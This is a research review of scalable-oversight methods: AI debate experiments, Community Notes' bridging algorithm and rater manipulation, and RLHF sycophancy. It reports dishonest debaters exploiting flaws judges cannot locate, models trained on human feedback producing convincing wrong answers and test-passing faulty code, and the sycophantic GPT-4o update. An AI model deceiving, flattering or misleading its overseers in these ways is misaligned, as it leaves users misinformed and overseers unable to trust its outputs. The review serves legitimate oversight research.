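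The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold a mistaken belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 was then right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but only from 4% to 20%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told each model to answer from the assigned viewpoint, but also to abandon it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the wrong answer may have been following the first instruction.

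### Style and sincerity

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people judged debates about detective stories. Changing how one side argued shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. An AI system rewarded for winning debates could therefore learn ways of arguing that help false answers as well as true ones.

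The truth would have some protection if AI debaters argued badly for claims they don't believe. Carro and colleagues tested four models on subjective questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, and found that the models argued more persuasively for what they believed. The researchers treated a model's answer as its belief if rewording the question didn't change it.

Yet when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without seeing the debates, it rated arguments that went against the beliefs of the model that made them as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, though they doubt this explanation carries over from people to AI.

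The judge's own opinions may explain both results. On any given question, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side in about 85% of the debates, regardless of who was defending it. Language models often share opinions, so a debater that argued for its own belief was probably arguing for the judge's belief too, and could win with the weaker argument. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that insincerity handicaps an AI debater. Jones and colleagues have better evidence of this, but only for human advisors.

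### Checking programs and puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) tested debate with a judge that could see everything. The stronger model, called the proposer, wrote a program for a competition problem or solved a logic puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 test. A second copy of the model, called the critic, decided whether it agreed with the answer and explained why. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

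The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy, because accuracy flatters a judge who approves everything. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

and averaged the two results. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct and the judge accepts them all. Its accuracy is 70%, but its *F*₁ is 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

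The table shows how much debate improved macro-F1 over consultancy. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves instead of just summarising what they had read.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
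| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programs | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programs | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Only the first three gains were statistically significant, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. In these three pairs, debate mainly helped judges accept fewer wrong answers, which is more useful for training than rejecting fewer right ones. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate at which they rejected right ones changed little.

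*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a case where a critic changed the judge's verdict. The problem was to build a tree, a branching diagram of connected points, whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total for *n* points is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave an input on which the program would fail, three points and a total of 3, which is impossible because the minimum is 5. The judge checked this small claim, without having to solve the problem itself, and rejected the program.

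This also helps to explain why the messages after the critic's first one rarely changed the verdict. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's first message gave the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate 94–99% of the time. Once a judge has confirmed that a program fails on a particular input, more argument can't add much. Elasky and colleagues caution that later exchanges might still be useful during training, which they didn't test.

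The critic also had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the successful pairs, the judge's score after reading the critic was within three points of the critic's own score, so the judge had in effect adopted the critic's verdicts. A judge that does this gains nothing from a critic no better than itself, and in the two unsuccessful pairs the critic's advantage over a judge working alone was roughly zero. The debating model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairs, including the two unsuccessful ones, so that ability alone was not enough.

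A correct objection doesn't help if the judge doesn't check it. In one gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge wrongly replied that the program handled 0 as a special case, and confidently approved the program.

The experiment had only five pairs, and the same two lacked both a skilled critic and a judge who habitually checked, so we can't tell which of the two matters more. The critics also had no incentive to mislead anyone. The experiment shows that a judge can benefit from a stronger model's honest second opinion, but it didn't test how well the truth does against a critic that is trying to deceive the judge.

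### Flaws that neither side can find

The critic in the tree problem won by pointing to a specific mistake. In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described arguments that contain a mistake nobody can locate. A large number can illustrate the problem:

1. A dishonest debater claims that a certain 600-digit number, *N*, is prime. In fact, *N* is the product of two different primes of about 300 digits each.
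2. To support the claim, the debater divides all the possible divisors up to the square root of *N* into 1,000 ranges, and states for each range that nothing in it divides *N*. Exactly one of these 1,000 statements is false, the one about the range that contains the smaller prime.
3. The honest debater knows that *N* isn't prime, because a quick test can show this without revealing the factors. But finding the false statement would mean factoring *N*, which would take today's computers far too long.
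4. The honest debater has to challenge one range and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the right one. Even after a lucky choice, the opponent divides that range into 1,000 smaller ones, and the honest debater must guess again.
5. The debate almost certainly ends with a number that really doesn't divide *N*. The judge checks it, finds that the dishonest debater's last statement is true, and declares the wrong winner.

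The dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is either, and doesn't need to. In the earlier example about counting primes, the honest debater could always say which half of the range had the wrong count. Here, the false argument is easy to make but practically impossible to refute, the reverse of what the 2018 debate proposal assumed.

In this example, the honest debater could show the judge the quick test, but many questions don't have one. An AI system might correctly conclude from patterns in a vast amount of data that a drug is dangerous, yet be unable to say which step of a long argument for the drug's safety is wrong.

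The judge can't solve the problem by rejecting every argument that the other side calls flawed. If *N* were prime, an honest debater could make the same 1,000 statements, and a dishonest opponent could insist that one of them was false without saying which. The judge couldn't tell the two debates apart, so the wrong side would sometimes win whether the judge trusted long arguments or distrusted them.

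### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller statements, as before. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each statement is true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a statement and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that statement.

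For *N*, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 statements a 99.9% chance of being true and still reject the prover's conclusion. At that rate, one of the statements will be false on average, and one false statement is enough to make the conclusion wrong. The prover could win only if it knew which probabilities were off, but it doesn't know where the flaw is. If it bet at fair odds that randomly chosen statements were true, it would win 999 times in 1,000 on average, but the one loss would cancel out all those small gains.

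The proposal assumes that the judge is right about the smallest statements, where the debate ends. It also assumes that the estimator has roughly as much computing power as the prover, because otherwise the prover could find errors in the probabilities that the estimator couldn't avoid. The most demanding assumption is that correct answers have stable arguments, in which small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion.

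Two examples show what stability means. Suppose a conclusion needs all of 1,000 independent steps to be true. If each step has a 99.99% chance of being true, the conclusion has a 90% chance, but if each has a 99.9% chance, that drops to 37%. An estimator could hardly tell 99.99% from 99.9%, so this argument is unstable. Now suppose a conclusion needs at least three of five independent tests to be right. If each test is 90% reliable, the conclusion has a 99.1% chance, and at 89% reliability it still has a 98.9% chance, so this argument is stable.

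Stability protects an honest prover from a dishonest estimator. To reject the conclusion from the five tests, the estimator would have to rate the tests far below their true reliability, and the prover could point to one of those ratings. In the argument with 1,000 steps, the estimator could reject a true conclusion by rating each step very slightly too low, leaving the prover no glaring error to point to.

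The method therefore prevents arguments with unfindable flaws from winning, but true conclusions also lose if their only arguments are long and fragile. Mathematical proofs are fragile in this way, but a computer can check a formal proof step by step, which nobody can do for a long argument that a new AI system is safe. The 2025 result is a theorem about debaters who meet these assumptions. It is still unknown whether most questions that matter for oversight have stable arguments.

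### Letting the advisers change their minds

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) dropped the rule that each side must keep defending its answer. Two AI advisers start with different answers to a question and look for the crux, the premise or step they disagree about. After each exchange, each adviser can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or run out of turns, and a weaker model then reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

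On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% of the time with ordinary debate. Choosing at random between the advisers' two answers would have been right about 50% of the time, so ordinary debate did not help these judges.

Jiang and colleagues also explain the difference mathematically. Let *T* be the probability that the advisers end up agreeing on the right answer, *D* the probability that they still disagree at the end, and *q* the probability that the judge picks the right side of a disagreement. A judge who nearly always accepts what the advisers agree on will be right with probability

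$$a \approx T + qD$$

In ordinary debate the advisers always disagree, so the judge's accuracy is *q*. Suppose *q* is 55%, and collaborating advisers agree on the right answer 50% of the time, agree on the wrong one 20% of the time, and disagree the other 30%. The judge's accuracy with collaboration is then 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.30, or 66.5%. If *q* is the same in both methods, collaboration does better whenever the share of the advisers' agreements that are right is greater than *q*. In this example, that share is 71%.

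This comparison assumes that the advisers are trying to find the truth. Jiang and colleagues assume that they generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and the experiment included only questions where at least one adviser started with the right answer. Collaboration seems more vulnerable than debate to a dishonest model, though Jiang and colleagues argue that the two are similarly vulnerable. In debate, the side with the right answer can't concede, so the judge always hears its case. In collaboration, a dishonest adviser can persuade the other one, and the judge then sees two experts who agree. Two copies of the same model might also share a mistake or a reason to mislead. Collaboration may well be the better way to get answers from models that developers already trust, but debate was meant for untrusted models.

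### Proposals without a checkable answer

All these experiments on accuracy used questions with known answers, but supervisors will also have to choose between research plans whose merits may not become clear for years. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI models on this task with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing.

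A score of 60% on 92 pairs is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near 50% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below 50%. These models are far better than their predecessors at mathematics and programming, so skill on problems with checkable answers evidently doesn't guarantee good judgement about research.

The experts' choices are also only a substitute for ground truth. If people match them 77% of the time, some of the choices are probably debatable or wrong, and a model that disagreed with the experts could occasionally be right. A critic would face the same lack of ground truth. It can prove a program wrong by naming an input that breaks it, but its objection to a research plan usually gives the judge another opinion to weigh.

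## Crowd fact-checking in Community Notes

A judge who does only slightly better than a coin flip is of little use alone, but a large group of such judges can be very accurate. The French mathematician Condorcet proved this in 1785. Suppose 101 people each have a 55% chance of judging a claim correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

$$P = \sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\, 0.55^k\, 0.45^{101-k} \approx 0.84$$

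where *k* is the number of people who judge correctly.

The result depends heavily on people judging independently. If all 101 people believe the same newspaper, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is right only 55% of the time. If they follow the newspaper on half of all claims and judge independently on the rest, the majority is right about 70% of the time, and adding more people could never raise that above 77.5%.

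Crowds also magnify a tendency to be wrong. If each person is right 45% of the time, a majority vote of 101 people is right only 16% of the time. Voting therefore does the most harm on questions where most people find the false answer more tempting.

### Laypeople compared with fact-checkers

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested whether ordinary people could do the work of professional fact-checkers. The study used 207 news articles from a set that Facebook's algorithms had picked out as candidates for fact-checking. Each of 1,128 Americans recruited online rated the accuracy of 20 randomly chosen articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. Three professional fact-checkers independently researched all 207 articles.

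The researchers then averaged the ratings of small groups balanced between Democrats and Republicans. The table shows the results for people who also saw the publisher's name.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One fact-checker with another | 0.62 |
| 8 laypeople with the fact-checkers' average | 0.58 |
| 22 laypeople with the fact-checkers' average | 0.66 |

Allen and colleagues conclude that a small crowd can match professional fact-checkers. But the comparison somewhat favors the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers is less erratic than any one of them and therefore easier to agree with. A fourth fact-checker whose ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with those of each of the others would have a correlation of about 0.72 with their average. By that standard, 22 laypeople did slightly worse than one additional fact-checker would. This is still impressive for people who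 hadn't read the article, and ten of their ratings cost only about 90 cents.

When the researchers compared a true article with one that wasn't, groups of 26 rated the true one higher 86% of the time, a truth advantage of 72 points. That share was at least 90% for articles on which the fact-checkers agreed unanimously and 74–78% for the rest. Keeping only the better half of the raters didn't significantly improve the results, which fits Condorcet's reasoning that independent mistakes tend to cancel out in a large enough group.

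These raters couldn't choose their articles, so nobody could gather friends to vote on a particular one. Allen and colleagues warn that the results may not apply where people choose what to rate, as on Birdwatch, which Twitter launched in January 2021.

### How the algorithm chooses notes

In Community Notes, formerly called Birdwatch, volunteers on X write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Ordinary users see a note only if an algorithm classes it as helpful.

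At first, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be favourable, which one political side could achieve by turning out in large numbers. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It codes the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n* as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

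- *μ* is a baseline for how favourably people rate notes in general.
- *i*_u is the rater's leniency.
- *i*_n is the note's own helpfulness, which decides whether X shows it.
- *f*_u and *f*_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. If they have the same sign, their product is positive, and the model expects the rater to like the note more.

The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from how they have rated other notes, without requiring them to state their politics. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that, in practice, the rater's viewpoint term closely matches political ideology, with negative values on the left and positive ones on the right.

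The basic procedure has four steps:

1. The algorithm leaves out notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who have rated fewer than ten notes.
2. It finds the values that best fit the remaining ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on helpfulness is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoint, so the algorithm credits a note with helpfulness only when viewpoint can't explain its ratings.
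3. It gives the notes provisional labels, then drops raters whose early ratings matched those labels less than about two-thirds of the time.
4. It repeats the calculation without those raters. X shows a note if *i*_n is above 0.40 and *f*_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, the current basic rule according to Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*.

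A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose the baseline is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient (*i*_u = 0), left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1. Ignoring the penalties, the model fits the two groups' average ratings of a note when

$$0.2 + i_n - f_n = \text{left average}, \qquad 0.2 + i_n + f_n = \text{right average}$$

| | Note A | Note B |
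|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 90% of 50 | 10% of 10 |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 80% of 50 | 100% of 90 |
| All raters who find it helpful | 85% | 91% |
| Viewpoint, *f*_n | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Helpfulness, *i*_n | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Does X show it? | Yes | No |

Note B gets more favourable ratings overall and would have passed the old 84% rule. It fails the new one because its support comes almost entirely from one side.

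### Agreement as a stand-in for truth

The algorithm treats agreement between raters with opposing politics as a sign that a note is accurate, and none of these steps checks the facts directly. This relies on the idea that people with opposing politics tend to make different mistakes. If a thousand right-leaning raters approve of a note, they may all be making the same mistake, so counting them separately adds little evidence. If left-leaning raters also approve, their agreement is less likely to come from political bias and more likely to reflect the note's accuracy.

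This reasoning fails when both sides share an error. Left- and right-leaning Americans might both approve of a note that repeats a flattering myth about American history, and the algorithm would treat their agreement as evidence of quality. The algorithm also represents viewpoint as a single number, so it can't correct for biases unrelated to the main political divide, such as those involving age, race or class, which Truong and colleagues mention.

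It also fails when one side doesn't want to hear the truth. In the simplified example, a true note that 95% of left-leaning raters and 20% of right-leaning raters found helpful would score 0.375, so X would not show it. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes the belief that American elections are rigged as an article of faith in the MAGA movement. A note correcting that belief would probably need approval from some of the people who hold it.

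Raters also judge helpfulness, which is broader than accuracy. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that people may reject a well-sourced note because it sounds argumentative, or accept a misleading one because it fits what they already believe.

### How accurate the notes are, and how few appear

The notes that X shows seem to be mostly accurate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system for X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines found 97% of them entirely accurate. However, vaccines are a favourable topic because note writers can cite medical authorities.

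Most proposed notes never appear. From January 2021 to January 2025, only 8.3% reached helpful status, after an average delay of 26 hours, according to figures cited by Truong and colleagues. Another study they cite found that X never showed a note on 74% of the misleading posts for which someone had written an accurate one.

These figures limit how large the truth advantage can be. Suppose 90% of proposed notes are accurate, X shows 8.3% of all notes, and 97% of the notes it shows are accurate. An accurate note then has about a 9% chance of appearing, and an inaccurate one about 2.5%. Accuracy makes a note more than three times as likely to appear, but the truth advantage is only 6.5 percentage points because over 90% of accurate notes don't appear either.

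A lack of ratings is a major reason that notes fail to reach helpful status. Notes that don't qualify as helpful or unhelpful stay in a category called "needs more ratings". Miller and colleagues report that 54% of the notes in this category had fewer than ten ratings, and in practice a note needs at least ten to be rated helpful. Many notes therefore fail without raters having disagreed about them.

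Community Notes may also run short of volunteers. Truong and colleagues report that 63% of new note writers were still active after six months in early 2023, but only 44% in late 2024. Contributors whose notes never appear are less likely to continue. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) points out that notes also often rely on the work of professional fact-checking organisations.

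Readers can't infer much from the absence of a note. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined posts that users had asked to have checked. On every topic, inaccurate posts got notes more often than accurate ones, but the share of all these posts with a visible note ranged from only 1.9% in sports to 5.1% in technology. If 45 of 100 such posts were false and five of those had notes, 40 of the 95 posts without notes (42%) would be false. Allen and colleagues warn that people may nevertheless assume that a claim without a warning has been verified.

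### What a note does to a post

Notes affect what people believe. In April 2022, Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, surveyed nearly 16,000 users. Those who saw a misleading tweet with a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the tweet's main claim than those who saw the tweet alone. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

But when the researchers instead asked whether the tweet was accurate, the notes made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that some people accept the factual correction but still feel that the tweet expresses a larger truth.

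In a separate experiment during normal use of Twitter, people who saw a note on a tweet were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the tweet. These experiments measured the effect of notes that the algorithm rated highly, not whether the notes were true, so a convincing false note might have had the same effect.

Slaughter and colleagues (2025) studied real posts on X using synthetic control. For each post that received a note, they combined data from similar posts without notes to match its popularity up to the moment the note appeared. They used the combined data to estimate how the post would have done without the note. They found that notes reduced reposts by about 46% after they appeared, but by less than 12% over a post's whole life.

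The two figures differ because most reposting happens before the note arrives. If 75% of reposts come before the note and the note prevents 46% of the rest, the total falls by only 11.5%. The same note would have prevented 46% of all reposts if X had attached it when the user first posted. Chuai and colleagues estimated a larger reduction of 62%, but that figure also describes spread after a note appears.

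Speed therefore matters, but so does collecting enough ratings to judge a note well. X began testing a new way of scoring notes in November 2025 after criticism that the system was too slow, according to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. In July 2026, Elon Musk said that X would send users direct messages about posts that receive notes (Campbell, 2026, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*). These messages could correct people who saw a post before its note appeared, but they can't undo reposts already made.

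### Partisan and coordinated rating

The rule that stops one side from pushing a note through also gives each side something close to a veto. Note A in the table scored 0.65. If right-leaning raters organised against it and their approval fell from 80% to 20%, its score would drop to 0.35 and X would hide it, even though left-leaning raters' approval hadn't changed.

Truong and colleagues tested this weakness by running X's published algorithm on simulated ratings, where they knew which notes were truly helpful. When every rater rated every note, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the helpful ones. With a realistic number of ratings, it usually missed more than 40%, even when all the raters were honest.

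The researchers then added dishonest raters who marked down notes they recognised as helpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the algorithm showed no helpful notes. Dishonest raters who targeted only notes with a particular political slant had to make up about 20% of raters to block all the helpful notes with that slant, and other notes were unaffected. Polarisation among the honest raters made such attacks easier. The filter in step 3 removes raters who disagree with the consensus, so it stops working once there are enough dishonest raters to shift it.

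An attack on that scale would be hard to organise, because the real data contained about 1.15 million raters, and 12% of them would be nearly 140,000 people. But removing a single note takes far fewer people, because the median human-written note gets ratings from only 23 (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026, *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*).

Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a Telegram channel that urged its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note about Jacqueline Kennedy as unhelpful. The note had reached helpful status in about three hours and lost it after about a day. Ordinary ratings might have had the same result, so this doesn't prove that the campaign worked. But researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least 20 other cases in which this channel or another urged subscribers to rate notes.

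Outsiders can investigate X's system because X publishes its algorithm and ratings. *Facebook Community Notes* explains that Meta, which ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States, also requires agreement among contributors who normally disagree. But Truong and colleagues note that Meta doesn't give researchers access to its data or algorithm. They cite Meta's early figures from 2025, which show that 70,000 contributors wrote about 15,000 notes and only about 6% were published.

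### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has allowed AI programs to propose notes, but human volunteers still rate them. Miller and colleagues report that X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of those that reached helpful status. DiResta found that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the system.

The daily number of helpful notes rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived, but some of the AI notes may have replaced human ones. For every 100 helpful notes a day before the change, there were 186 a year later. If the Community Writer still accounted for 52% of these, it wrote about 97 and everyone else wrote about 89, which is about 11 fewer than before. Most of its notes would then be a net gain.

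Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones on a scale from 0 to 1, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Comments suggest that raters found the AI notes more neutral and better sourced.

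Comparisons of how many notes succeed give conflicting results:

| Comparison | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker, same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| De and colleagues, all posts | 14.1% | 9.0% |

In Li and Bakker's test, X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so the human notes usually came first and collected more ratings. When the researchers counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness (0.21 compared with 0.18). In the broader comparison, AI writers may have done better partly because they worked on different posts. The Community Writer, for example, uses a model to skip posts that are unlikely to get a helpful note.

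Notes written jointly by people and AI have been less successful. In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which its Grok model drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' suggestions. De and colleagues found that the revisions improved the notes, especially when a suggestion challenged the draft's main claim. But only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status. They had a median of five raters, and their raters were more politically polarised than those of other notes.

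Neither Li and Bakker nor Miller and colleagues measured whether AI notes were more accurate than human ones. They measured approval, which X also rewards. X limits how many notes an AI writer can write each day based on its hit rate, which is the number of notes rated helpful minus those rated unhelpful, divided by all the notes that count. If 15 of 100 notes are rated helpful and five unhelpful, the hit rate is 10%, which allows 50 notes a day. A hit rate of 20% allows 500.

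X also trained one of the Community Writer's models on data about which notes people had found helpful. Other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to win approval and delete notes that get poor early ratings. One component does compare a note's claims about images and videos with its sources, which should catch some errors. But a program that maximises the share of its notes that win approval will avoid true notes that divide raters, so raters may never see the corrections that one side most resists.

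## Human ratings used to train and rank chatbots

X rewards its AI note writers for approval by letting successful ones post more notes. Chatbot developers go further and change the model itself until it gives answers that people rate highly. The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score.
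3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard way to turn wins and losses into ratings. If two answers have scores *r*_A and *r*_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If 75% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting scores differ by ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. The scores don't measure accuracy separately, so a true answer scores higher only if raters tend to choose it.

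Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a wrong one that sounds better. Raters who spot the mistake choose the correct answer. The rest go by how the answers sound, and 30% of them choose the correct one. If half of all raters spot the mistake, 65% choose the correct answer, and it scores 0.62 higher than the wrong one. If a fifth spot it, 44% choose the correct answer, and the wrong one scores 0.24 higher. The two answers score equally when about 29% of raters spot the mistake. Below that share, raters as a group prefer the wrong answer, and hiring more raters of the same kind wouldn't change that.

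Training can also magnify raters' slight preference. In the second case, the raters favour the wrong answer by only 56% to 44%, but a chatbot that only maximised its score would give that answer every time. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model, so the real effect is smaller.

### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy in human ratings that Anthropic had used for training. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and tested which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though raters also favoured truthful answers. The effect of matching beliefs was small, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six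 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether chatbot ratings reward truth or agreement when the user is wrong, using 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they compared a correction that explained the user's mistake with a persuasive answer that endorsed it, chosen from 4,096 attempts. The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers who couldn't look anything up also tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

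The reward model did far worse when the correction came without an explanation, scoring the false answer higher 95% of the time. Part of that result must reflect higher scores for fuller answers rather than for flattery. But a chatbot trained on these scores would still learn to favour detailed false answers over brief true ones.

A confident tone can also mislead raters. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that raters preferred more assertive answers, and that factual errors counted too little in their overall preference scores. It also found preliminary evidence that training on these scores makes models more assertive.

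Newer work suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker and less general than these results might imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how strongly each answer endorsed what the user said. They examined three collections of ratings, including HH-RLHF, the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues used. The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

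| Ratings | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowd workers) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In many comparisons the two answers were equally agreeable, and some of the largest gaps in HH-RLHF involved valid claims, where agreeing with the user was correct. Both findings weaken the theory that raters generally want flattery. Chatbot Arena is a troubling exception, because its voters favoured agreement most strongly on a type of claim where it was unjustified. These voters were often judging answers to their own questions, whereas the HH-RLHF workers only imagined having written the requests.

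Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on any of these ratings, so their study can't show how far training would magnify the gaps. Sharma and colleagues tracked Claude 2 during training and found that some forms of sycophancy increased. But the model was already sycophantic before this stage of training, so human ratings can't have been the only cause.

### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

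A model can learn to persuade its raters without being told to deceive them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on questions about long stories and on programming problems. For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they based the reward on passing the two simplest tests, because people checking programs in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

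Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training. They had three minutes for a story question, with the text in front of them, or ten minutes for a program, which they could run.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' errors, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
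| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved of their answers more often. In the first row, the rate at which evaluators chose the correct answer fell from 57.1% to 41.5%, so a truth advantage of 14 points became a disadvantage of 17. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers about stories. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

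Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They inspected the code and found that the reward models never received the stories. The chatbot received only a short opening section, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Training could therefore do little to make its answers correct, and mainly taught it to sound correct. The code also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems.

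The critics reran the experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes, this time with a newer model, full stories and other corrections. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

So the original figures are a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people. But the critics reran only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human evaluation, so the errors that remained at 72% accuracy might still have become more convincing. The critics also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. In their rerun, accuracy depended heavily on what the model and its grader could see, since the same kind of training produced accurate answers with the full story and answers little better than guesses without it.

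### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The same incentive affected a commercial product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong with the update. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy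 in check.

The automated tests before release looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new model also seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive results from users. The user trial was badly suited to detecting sycophancy, because someone who enjoys flattery will give it a thumbs-up in the trial as well as in the ratings used for training.

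By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when user trials look good.

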